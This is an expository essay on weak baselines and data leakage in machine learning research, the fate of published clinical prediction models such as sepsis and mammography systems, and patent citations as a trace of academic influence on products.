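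Careful re-tests can also disagree. Semenov and colleagues, in a separate study, ranked two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mainly because Semenov's team trained its models on less data per update, which suits optimizers that smooth out noise. They agree that even a very thorough comparison holds only for a certain range of hardware and training conditions.

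### Weak baselines in other fields

Researchers had earlier done a similar re-examination of recommender systems, which suggest things like films and products. For *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues searched the 2015 to 2018 proceedings of six conference series and found 26 relevant papers that proposed neural networks for the task. They could run the methods from only 12 of these papers with reasonable effort, even after writing to the authors and waiting 30 days for a reply.

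For those 12, the team used the original data and, in all but one case, the best reported settings. They also made 50 attempts to find good settings for each older method. The older methods beat 11 of the 12 neural networks. In eight cases, very simple methods were enough, such as recommending whatever similar customers had chosen. The remaining network was clearly better on only one dataset. Two of the effective older methods had appeared at leading conferences, yet hardly anyone used them as baselines.

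The main recommender conference opened a special track for this kind of work in 2020, and it grew from two papers in its first year to 22 in 2025, according to Said and Bellogín's review, *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026). But the track's papers mostly use the same few datasets and measures as the rest of the field, so they seldom check whether a result holds on others. Older problems also persist in newer research. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examined newer recommenders that try to infer what a user is looking for, and found that none of the original papers had released the code for its baselines. Without that code, other researchers can't see how hard the original authors tried to make the older methods work.

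Weak baselines are also common in physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than conventional software. Conventional solvers can trade accuracy for speed by dividing space into coarser blocks, so a fair comparison has to match the two methods on accuracy or running time. It also has to use an efficient conventional solver.

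Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional method, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten studies with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the conventional solver beat the published method. They chose mainly highly cited papers on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The most-cited paper in the review was one of the three whose method kept an advantage. Papers with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains, as one would expect if weak baselines were inflating the gains in the other papers.

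Only four of the 82 papers in the review reported that machine learning had done worse. If authors rarely publish failures, even a set of honest comparisons will look too favourable, because readers see only the ideas that worked. Re-tests can correct the results in published papers, but they cannot account for failures that were never published.

Until recently, a re-test like this took months of expert work. Ellington and colleagues instead had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, build the baselines. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers that each presented a new deep learning method, meaning one that uses neural networks with many layers. The papers were published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, Claude wrote a program that could run for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use an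 already trained model.

To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the team defined simple baseline strength:

simple baseline strength = (M_baseline − M_trivial) / (M_deep − M_trivial)

Here M_baseline is the score of Claude's program and M_deep is the published score of the deep learning method. M_trivial is the score of a rule that needs no real learning, such as always giving the most common answer. A value of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial rule, and 1 means it equals the published method. In the cassava example, answering "healthy" every time scored 60%, the properly tuned older model scored 92%, and the new model scored 94%. The older model's strength is (92 − 60) / (94 − 60) ≈ 94%.

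Over the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical baseline equalled or beat the published method. On six tasks, it reached less than half of the published gain, and in all six Claude had to work from raw data such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms. Strength was near 100% on some other tasks with similar data, so raw data alone doesn't explain the low scores.

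The published methods can still be valuable despite the median of 95.5%, because the last few percent may be the hardest to gain and matter most, as with Wagstaff's mushrooms. Not all the baselines were simple, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used PyTorch, a standard neural network toolkit. For most tasks, Claude could also read the published score in the documentation, though not the test answers. Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with the scores in the papers without rerunning the deep learning methods, so differences in how they rebuilt the tasks could favour either side. Still, if half an hour of computing can match a method from a leading journal, the method's authors or reviewers could have found that out before publication.

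In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) looked for weak baselines in graph learning, which deals with networks of connected items, such as atoms in a molecule or papers that cite each other. Ritzert used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers, then checked each baseline against results for the same method elsewhere, without rerunning any experiments. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one baseline scored significantly below a value that another paper had already published. In 38.5% of the cases Ritzert measured, the better value would have closed at least half of the gap between the baseline and the state of the art.

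The 67.1% figure probably overestimates how many authors neglected their baselines. Ritzert did not correct for multiple tests and counted a paper if even one of its baselines was too low. If a paper reports 20 baseline scores and each has a 2.5% chance of looking too low by luck, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The highest published score for a method may also be partly due to luck, and some papers may have used slightly different test conditions. But these problems cannot explain the larger gaps. The rate was lower on a group of benchmarks whose organisers keep a public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up how well a method should do.

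### Data leakage

A strong baseline can't reveal every false gain. Some come from data leakage, where a model's training includes information it should not have, which inflates its test score. Suppose the 10,000 cassava photographs show only 2,000 plants, with five pictures of each. If the student divides the photographs at random, nearly every test picture will show a plant that also appears in the training set. The model can score well by recognising individual plants, without learning what the disease looks like. Keeping all the pictures of each plant in the same set would prevent this.

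Re-testers who reuse the original split of the data will get the same inflated score. A better baseline may not help, because it can benefit from the leak too, so someone has to examine the data itself. McGreivy and Hakim list leakage as a common cause of reproducibility problems, and they cite a survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that gathered evidence of such problems in 294 papers from 17 fields that use machine learning. In their recommender study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found a different fault in how one paper split its data, and they had to search for new settings for that paper's method.

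Researchers can keep using a faulty dataset long after others have found the problem. Ritzert points to a group of small graph datasets, including Texas and Squirrel, whose known faults include leakage of test data. Among 2025 conference papers that used any of five common groups of graph benchmarks, 42.4% used this group, and its popularity has been rising. Some of these datasets barely test graph learning. In 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell, another dataset in the group, every graph method in the paper scored below the best known result for a plain neural network that ignores the graph's connections.

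Leakage is harder to rule out for models trained on much of the public internet, because their training data may include the test answers, so Ellington and colleagues did not let Claude use models that others had trained. They acknowledge that Claude's own training data may have included some of the papers or datasets.

### Which methods the re-tests cover

None of these studies drew a random sample of AI research. Zhao and colleagues chose their changes by hand to cover different parts of the transformer. Wen and colleagues picked optimizers that were popular, recent or typical of a larger group. Ellington and colleagues needed papers with public data, whose authors may have been more careful than average. The samples are also small. Even if the 19 transformer changes were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 33%.

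These re-tests also tend to leave out the biggest successes, because these become part of the baseline. Two of the changes that helped in the 2021 study were SwiGLU, an activation function, and RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling a model's internal numbers. By 2026 both were so common that Zhao and colleagues included them in their standard model. Each new idea therefore has to improve on a design that already contains the best earlier ones. A field could make steady progress this way even if most of its papers add nothing.

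A company may still use a method after an unimpressive re-test. Wen and colleagues predicted from their smaller models that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its large model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. The variant may behave differently from the original, or the prediction may not hold for much larger models. Moonshot's choice doesn't settle whether Muon is better for large models, but it is a reason not to reject a method after tests on small ones.

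Methods from companies fail too. AttnRes, which had one of the worst scores in the Tencent study, came from Moonshot's Kimi Team. In the 2021 study, making all the layers of a transformer share the same parameters lowered the score on language understanding from about 72 to 64.5, although it also cut the number of parameters by more than two thirds, as intended. Zhenzhong Lan, a co-author of the study, had helped develop the idea. Academic incentives alone therefore can't explain why methods fail to transfer, but a few cases are not enough to compare the failure rates of companies and universities. Such a comparison would also have to account for who ran the test. In the 2021 study, ideas from the team's own codebase did unusually well, perhaps because methods work best in the software where their inventors developed them.

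## Following published medical models to the bedside

Rerunning an experiment can show whether a method beats a fair baseline, but not whether anyone went on to use it. Medicine has the best records for finding that out. Clinical prediction models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition or will develop one. Researchers publish these models in journals that large databases index, and anyone who later tests a model will usually cite the original paper, so a reviewer can start with a set of old papers and look up what happened to each model.

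### What became of 109 models

Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed a random sample of published models to see whether they were tested further and used in care. They screened 10,660 records from two medical databases and found 109 papers, published between 1995 and 2020, that each developed an eligible model. In February 2022 they searched for publications citing those papers, and checked 5,821 publications for external validations and impact assessments. They also asked the papers' authors whether clinicians had ever used the models on patients outside research.

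All 109 papers used regression, which in its simplest form is a formula that adds up weighted risk factors such as age and blood pressure. Many authors would not have called this AI, and the results may not carry over to neural networks. But a printed formula is easier to take to another hospital than a neural network, so these models had a fairly good chance of being used elsewhere.

Eighteen of the 109 papers (17%) had a model externally validated after publication. Including validations in the original papers raises the total to 25 (23%). Some papers were only a year or two old at the time of the search, so Arshi and colleagues also used the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each paper only for the years in which it could be followed. This gave a 16% chance of validation within ten years (95% confidence interval 8% to 23%), so the low figure is not just a result of looking too early. It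 may still be too low, because citation searches like this one found only 20% to 54% of the relevant papers in earlier tests. The researchers searched two databases to reduce this problem.

Validation is less rare than the 17% suggests, but researchers seem to test a few models repeatedly and most others not at all. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), a companion paper by the same group, estimated that researchers published about 148,000 papers on new models and 36,000 external validation papers between 1995 and 2020, or roughly one validation paper for every four on new models. In the sample of 109, a single model accounted for 25 of the 66 validation papers.

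Only one model had any impact assessments. It had two, published six and eight years after the original paper, and both found better outcomes. Arshi and colleagues class both designs as pre-experimental. Such designs, which include comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts the model, can't rule out that care improved for some other reason.

Survey replies covered 34 papers, and for 17 of them the authors reported that clinicians had used the model in practice. Only four of the 17 models had an external validation after publication. Two had one in the original paper, so clinicians used at least 11 without any published test on other patients. None had an impact assessment.

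Half of the respondents' models were in use, but this doesn't mean that half of all published models are. Nobody replied for the other 75 papers. If none of their models were in use, the rate for the whole sample would be

17 / 109 ≈ 16%

and if all of them were, it would be

(17 + 75) / 109 = 92 / 109 ≈ 84%

The true rate is probably between these extremes and below 50%, because authors whose model is in use have more reason to answer a survey about it. If the models without replies were in use half as often as the others, the overall rate would be about 33%. The two groups were similar in methodological quality, accuracy and validation, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show whether anyone used the models without replies.

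The extent of use also varied widely. The typical model was in use at five sites, but the middle half of the answers ranged from one site to 347. A score that one doctor applies in one ward counts the same as a score used in hundreds of hospitals, and authors may overstate how far their work has spread or not know. Even so, the lower bound of 16% is hard to reconcile with some of the more pessimistic accounts, such as the claim by Florian Markowetz, a cancer researcher in Cambridge, that "almost none of these tools ever help anyone" (Markowetz (2024), in *All models are wrong and yours are useless*). He may still be right, since a model can be used without helping anyone, and only one of the 109 models had a published study of whether it helped.

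### Intensive care and kidney disease

Reviews of newer AI models find much less clinical use, though they measure it differently. Intensive care should suit AI, because monitors and laboratories produce data on each patient all day. In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) collected 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024 and placed each on their hospital adaptation of the nine-step technology readiness scale.

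| Level | Meaning in intensive care | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or below | An idea, or a model built on past records | 936 (74%) |
| 5 | Tested on data from another setting | 302 (24%) |
| 6 | Running live, with the results hidden from staff | 5 |
| 7 | Tested as part of the staff's work | 5 |
| 8 | Tested for its effect on care | 15 |
| 9 | In full routine use | 0 |

Only 25 studies, or 2%, had reached level 6 or higher. The share of studies with external validation rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024, so researchers had evidently responded to some of the criticism, but the share at level 6 or higher rose only from 1% to 3%. One likely reason is that a team can train a model on one public dataset and validate it on another without speaking to a hospital. Thirty studies used generative AI, all large language models, and none had put its system into clinical work. That finding is over two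 years old, and hospitals may have made considerable use of language models since.

The lack of papers at level 9 doesn't mean that no models are in routine use, because a hospital that uses a system every day has little reason to write a research paper about it. Berkhout and colleagues also graded papers rather than following individual models, so a model that appeared in a level 4 paper in 2021 and went into use in 2024 still counts as level 4. Even if every model succeeded and produced one development paper, one validation paper and one clinical paper, only a third of the papers would be clinical. The actual 2% is so far below a third that many models must have stopped early, but it isn't the percentage of models that succeeded.

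Research on kidney disease shows the same pattern. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies published since 2021. They found no evidence of deployment for 159 of them. Nine presented a prototype or an app, and one retrospectively studied a system in use. None measured prospectively whether a model helped patients. The reviewers searched one database and relied on what the papers reported, so they could have missed later use.

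Many of these models were unlikely to be useful from the start. Sixty of the 169 studies used the same 400 patient records, from the UCI archive that Wagstaff had complained about in 2012. Although most of the papers use the language of prediction, 122 studies (72%) detected existing kidney disease, often from the blood measurements that doctors use to diagnose it. A model can score close to 100% on that task and add almost nothing to what a doctor already knows. Only 46 studies clearly forecast a later event, such as kidney failure, and none of these used the public benchmark data.

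The forecasting studies, which addressed real clinical questions, were also more likely to include external validation. Sixteen of the 46 did (35%), compared with five of the other 123 (4%). Scores often dropped in external validation. One model's AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.93 in internal testing to 0.85 in external validation. A doctor still has much better reason to trust such a model than a benchmark model with 99% accuracy, even though its reported score is lower.

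Estimates of how many models are validated vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a validation rate of under 1% for 10,462 machine learning algorithms gathered from 220 earlier reviews, far below the 17% for regression papers and 24% for intensive care. Researchers often try several algorithms in a single paper and would take only the best one further, so counting algorithms gives a lower rate than counting papers.

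### Where models stop

A model has to get through several steps before it reaches patients, and the reasons for stopping differ from one to the next.

The first step is choosing a question, and free data strongly influences that choice. Of the intensive care studies that developed a model, 46% used MIMIC, a public collection of records from a hospital in Boston. A student can download it and have a result within months, without negotiating for access to a local hospital's records. But the student then tends to predict whatever the records contain. Every hospital records deaths, and about a third of the intensive care studies at level 5 or below predicted death, compared with none of the 25 clinical studies.

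A doctor can't tell from a forecast of death what to do. Markowetz gives the same explanation for what happened to his own work. He and his colleagues sorted colon cancers into subtypes with different survival times. Other researchers cited the papers heavily, but as far as he can tell no hospital regularly uses the subtypes, because they aren't linked to a decision such as which drug to give. Intensive care studies that analysed images or video had reached the clinical levels more often, 13 of 62 compared with 12 of the other 1,201. Berkhout and colleagues don't explain the gap. Perhaps it exists because a doctor who takes a scan already needs it read, so the software fits into a decision that somebody is about to make.

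The next step, external validation, needs another hospital's data. Someone has to get permission to use it, match up two sets of records that name and measure things differently, and pay for the work. According to Berkhout and colleagues, most funding goes to developing new models and little to putting existing ones into practice. In a companion paper, Arshi's group likewise suggests that funders' emphasis on novelty discourages people from evaluating existing models.

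Authors also often make it impossible for anyone else to validate their models. About two thirds of the 109 papers left out the complete formula, which would have taken almost no effort to print. Without it, another hospital could not calculate a patient's risk exactly as the authors did. Models presented in a usable form, whether as a formula, a chart or a points score, were later validated at about four times the rate of the others. The margin of error is wide (1.6 to 11 times), and authors who take the trouble to print a points score may also have better models.

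A model that passes validation may still need data that ordinary hospitals don't have, and further testing can't fix that. Research collections can include a tumour's DNA, its gene activity and several kinds of images, all from the same patient. Markowetz writes that a doctor in a normal clinic may have only one stained slide and some DNA.

Running a model on live patients is harder still, because someone must connect it to the hospital's computers, get approvals and keep it working. Deng and colleagues point out that a test on old records fits into a normal research timetable, while a live test needs far more coordination. A live test may also reveal unnoticed problems, such as a measurement that arrives too late to be useful, which may discourage researchers from trying one.

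Regulation is another obstacle. Software that guides treatment often counts as a medical device, which needs a CE mark in Europe and approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. Companies plan for this from the start and employ people to handle it. University groups rarely do, though Markowetz has found regulators more willing to help than their reputation suggests.

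None of this later work does much for an academic career. Markowetz writes that publishing one more model, however useless, will help a researcher more than working out how to fit an established model into a hospital's software. He gives the example of Predict Breast, a tool that estimates how much different treatments would improve a woman's chances of survival after surgery for early breast cancer. It needs only facts that almost every doctor has, such as the patient's age and the size of the tumour. By early 2024 doctors around the world had used it 2.5 million times, including 450,000 in the previous year. Its developers never published it in a high-impact journal. Major funders turned down their applications because the funders thought the tool was unlikely to be widely used, and a charitable donation paid for its CE mark.

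Predict Breast shows that academics can get a model to patients without a company, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. Its developers also needed outside money for something a company would have budgeted for.

The steps help explain why at least 16% of the regression models were in use while only 2% of the intensive care studies had reached the clinic. A doctor can work out a points score on paper, without connecting anything to the hospital's computers and before anyone has validated the score. A neural network that reads a patient's monitor every few minutes can't be used this way. The simpler models may therefore have spread more easily because nobody had to validate them first.

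### Do company products do better?

Companies can pay for the later steps, and some already have their software in hospitals, but this may not lead to better care. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly, is a good test because both universities and companies have built models to predict it.

Academic research on sepsis is much like that on kidney disease. In *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, González Garcés, Valencia García and colleagues (2026) found 37 studies of models for intensive care. Most of the studies used past records, and few included external validation. Some of the models may have recognised sepsis that had already begun.

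Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospitals their software for patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were soon using it. The best-known independent test came out only in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model had an AUC of 0.63 in that test. This means that given one patient who went on to develop sepsis and one who didn't, the model would give the first a higher score 63% of the time. It caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Across several validations elsewhere, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

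One suspected fault was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctor's suspicion. In 2022, Epic released a second version that dealt with this and other criticisms, and each hospital could adjust it using data from its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version produced the alerts that staff saw, while the old one ran silently in the background, so both scored the same patients. The new version was better at all four systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

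Most of the new version's alarms were still false. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it did best, about 18 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. Set to catch 60% of cases, the alarm would flag about 11 of those 18. It would also wrongly flag 4% of the other 982 patients, or about 39 people, so only roughly one in five of the 50 flagged patients would have sepsis. This is hard to avoid with any sepsis model, because patients without sepsis so outnumber those with it that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

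The comparison has limitations. All four health systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients, so the results may not hold for a hospital that skips that step. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The study was also not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

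By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Unlike most academic models, Epic's reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had shown that it worked, and many customers kept using it even after outsiders found that it often failed. Wong and colleagues add that the new version was generally less accurate than the published results for COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch, three models that came out of American universities. Those results come from different patients and different definitions of sepsis, so the ranking is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that the company had the better algorithm.

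Google's eye-screening system had done well in tests but met a different difficulty in real clinics. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 1,500 eye doctors for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, and half of them worked in Bangkok. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Google's researchers and Thai doctors tested the system on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess, so the test could not show how the system would perform on blurred or dark photographs.

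Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using the system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected how well the model performed and how the nurses worked. In the existing routine, a nurse looked at each photograph before sending it to an eye doctor, and some nurses could judge the images better than others. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited the study as evidence that the technology was not yet working well in practice, despite the progress in research.

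Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported on the system's use with patients in Thailand's screening programme. The system found 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who checked the same images, and was about as good as the specialists at clearing healthy eyes. Google helped to pay for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. The study measured accuracy, not whether fewer people went blind. Still, a verdict based on the 2020 study alone would have been out of date within two years, and the same could be true of many models that reviewers classify as early-stage.

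Google could afford to send researchers to observe clinics and then continue the project. A university group with a three-year grant would probably have published the accuracy result and moved to another project.

### A university trial of a company's product

The best evidence that an AI product improves care comes from a university trial of a company's software. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the national breast screening programme. In the MASAI trial, researchers at Lund University tested whether Transpara, a product of the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, could safely take over part of this work. Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

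The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this system or to the usual two readers, which avoided the selection effects that make other comparisons hard to interpret. Early results showed 29% more cancers detected in the AI group and 44% fewer readings for radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, since some would never have caused any harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment was due. These are the cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reading, published the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers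 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which gives a ratio of

1.55 / 1.76 ≈ 0.88

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, and the result narrowly met that criterion.

Based on this ratio, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. The trial can't establish this reduction, because the ratio's confidence interval includes 1 (no difference) and a gap this large could easily be chance (p = 0.41). A panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* called the reduction non-significant.

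The evidence is firmer for a gain in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Detecting harmless cancers would also raise sensitivity, but the panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die. On the evidence so far, AI greatly reduced radiologists' reading without making screening worse, and probably improved screening somewhat.

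The funders named in the paper were all Swedish public bodies or charities, and did not include ScreenPoint. However, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, had already written a study with a ScreenPoint employee, in which they ran the company's software on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*).

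ScreenPoint's contribution was probably a finished product rather than a uniquely good algorithm. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares models on data from Norway's screening programme, where one trained in-house had an AUC of 0.925 and two commercial products had 0.928 and 0.921. A hospital can more easily install a product with a CE mark and a company to maintain it than an in-house research model. Lång says getting started means adding the software to existing computer systems, and many Swedish regions had already begun to do so when the final results came out.

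MASAI also had advantages that most projects lack. Sweden already invited women to regular screening, kept track of later cancers and was short of breast radiologists, so the software had a clear decision to help with. The trial still took almost five years to get from its first patient, in April 2021, to the published result. By then there was a newer version of the software. The Norwegian comparison found that version 2.1 of one commercial product gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, the version number used in MASAI. The newer version is probably an improvement, but no trial of MASAI's size has tested it.

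These three products are famous cases, two of them famous for their problems, so they don't support a general claim that companies do better or worse than universities. They do fit what the economic theory predicts about late stages, since each company got its software into clinics on a scale that few academic groups manage. However, university researchers found out how well two of the three products worked, in Epic's case years after hospitals had started to rely on the product.

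### The evidence behind authorised products

Regulatory approval doesn't necessarily fill this gap, because the evidence behind it may not be public. Berkhout and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI products in which 9% had a prospective study for monitoring the product after it went on sale, and fewer than 2% provided a detailed scientific publication on safety and efficacy. These figures describe what was made available, so companies may have given the regulator test results that they never published. The figures also don't count randomised trials directly. Deng and colleagues cite a separate 2024 review that found 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice, whether or not the system was an authorised product. Most took place at a single centre and measured diagnostic performance more than benefit to patients.

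Some products have much better evidence than this. The FDA cleared its first AI system for diabetic eye disease in 2018, after a prospective trial with 900 patients in primary care, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. The system found 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease. Researchers later tested a rival product, EyeArt, on 30,000 consecutive patients at three British screening centres. Eye screening may be unusual, because a specialist can check the software's answer against the same photograph.

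Missing publications make it hard to compare companies with universities from papers alone. Reviewers can count failed academic models because papers describe them, but companies usually publish nothing about the models they abandon and may not publish their successes either. For example, hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's new sepsis model when Wong and colleagues reported how well it had done in the company's own tests, and they cited a video call with two people from Epic as their source.

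## Tracing working products back to papers and grants

Following old papers forward, as the reviews of medical models did, mostly turns up work that nobody used. Academic research looks much better when working products are traced back to their origins. Researchers have done this on a large scale with patents and in more detail for single inventions. Public funders could also check what became of the projects they paid for, but the European Union did little of this for AI.

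### Patents that cite papers

US patent applicants must list the earlier work they know of that bears on whether their invention is new. Most of it is older patents, but research papers count too, and patent examiners add references of their own. The lists therefore record which papers an applicant or examiner thought relevant to an invention.

The references are free text and full of mistakes. One Apple patent on touch screens calls the researcher Ken Hinckley "Kinkley" and dates a 1985 conference paper to 2000. Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi built a dataset that copes with much of this, matching 22 million patent references to entries in a database of papers. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, used it to study human-computer interaction, the field that designs and tests ways for people to use computers. They took 23,432 papers that four of its conferences published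 between 1980 and 2018, and found that patents had cited 20.1% of them. They also ran the same count for three areas of AI:

| Field | Conferences | Papers that patents cite | Average time from paper to patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | 25% | 10 years |
| Human-computer interaction | CHI, CSCW, UIST, UbiComp | 20.1% | 10.5 years |
| Language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 11% | 13 years |
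| General AI | AAAI, IJCAI | 5% | 17 years |

The last row leaves out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so its 5% does not represent AI research as a whole. All four percentages are also too low, because the data end in 2018 and patents had little time to cite recent papers. Patents had cited roughly 30% to 50% of human-computer interaction papers from before about 2005. Allowing for the delay could also raise the general AI figure a lot, because patents take longest to cite papers in that field.

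However, many of the citations are weak evidence of influence. Lawyers and examiners help choose the references on a patent's front page, whereas those in the body of the text more often come from the inventors. Only 4.1% of the human-computer interaction papers were cited in the body of a patent, about a fifth of those with any patent citation, though this is still well above the 1.4% for science in general. In an earlier study that Cao and colleagues cite, 36 inventors rated 44% of their patents' references to research as important or very important, and another 34% as background.

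A patent also doesn't show that a product exists. Cao and colleagues mention an estimate that 97% of patents never earn back the cost of filing them. But patents also miss much real use, especially in software, because start-ups often launch products without patenting anything, and an engineer who builds on a university's published code doesn't have to cite it. The 5% could therefore be above or below the share of papers that contributed to something useful.

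For human-computer interaction, the typical gap between a paper and the patent citing it grew from around 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 years in 2014. Cao and colleagues suggest that research may be reaching industry less efficiently than it used to, but some of the increase is bound to come from their papers starting in 1980. In their data, the oldest paper a 1989 patent could cite was nine years old, compared with 34 years for a 2014 patent. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because Marx and Fuegi used papers going back to 1800 and found a similar rise across science, from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018.

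Inventors' patents cite their own research much sooner than other people's. In 2018 the gap between paper and patent was under 6.3 years for patents that cited an inventor's own paper, and over 14.6 years for the rest. Companies account for most of the self-citation, and Microsoft and Xerox alone make up 46% of it. This helps explain why patents had cited 35.5% of Microsoft's papers and 65.1% of Xerox's, compared with 25.2% of Carnegie Mellon University's and 26.9% of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's. The difference between companies and universities shrinks when self-citing patents are excluded. Microsoft's research division used to give staff a decorative cube for each new patent, so some of the companies' lead may reflect how keen they were to patent rather than how useful others found the work.

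### How three ideas reached products

The paper with the most patent citations in the study describes a tablet that could sense several fingers at once. S. K. Lee, William Buxton and Kenneth Smith presented it in 1985, after Lee had written a master's thesis on the device at the University of Toronto. Patents have cited the paper 708 times, while other researchers have cited it only 231 times, so a hiring committee judging it by academic citations would have badly underrated it. Apple's touch-screen patents cite both the paper and the thesis. Multi-touch took 22 years to become a product, and its best-known uses are Apple's iPhone and Microsoft's Surface.

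Buxton later called this slow pattern "the long nose of innovation". The computer mouse is another example. William English and Douglas Engelbart built the first one in 1965, but it became popular only in the 1990s, after Microsoft began selling mice in large numbers. Cao and colleagues think such delays are common because academics often explore what people might do with an early, expensive version of a technology, and companies then wait until the parts are cheap, reliable and efficient enough. By that time the researchers have usually moved on. On average, papers cited by patents reached their peak in academic citations after 5.7 years and received their first patent citation after 7.5 years.

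The Toronto tablet shows that academics had the idea early, but the citations can't show that Apple's engineers learned it from them, because applicants also cite similar inventions to explain how their own differs.

Current AI has too many origins to trace in a single line from paper to product. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a short history. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, working at two American universities, formally introduced backpropagation, which calculates how much each of a network's parameters contributed to its error. Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, at the University of Toronto, later found an efficient way to train networks with many layers, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University introduced the ImageNet collection of pictures. Many later breakthroughs, including Microsoft's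 ResNet for images, Google's transformer and OpenAI's GPT models, came mostly from companies.

A chatbot built on a GPT model therefore depends on work from both universities and companies. Backpropagation dates from 1986, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Few engineers would think to cite a 1986 paper for a calculation that every neural network toolkit performs automatically, so the most widely used academic ideas can disappear from the citation record. Similarly, the best changes to the transformer became part of the baseline in later re-tests, so those tests didn't count them as improvements.

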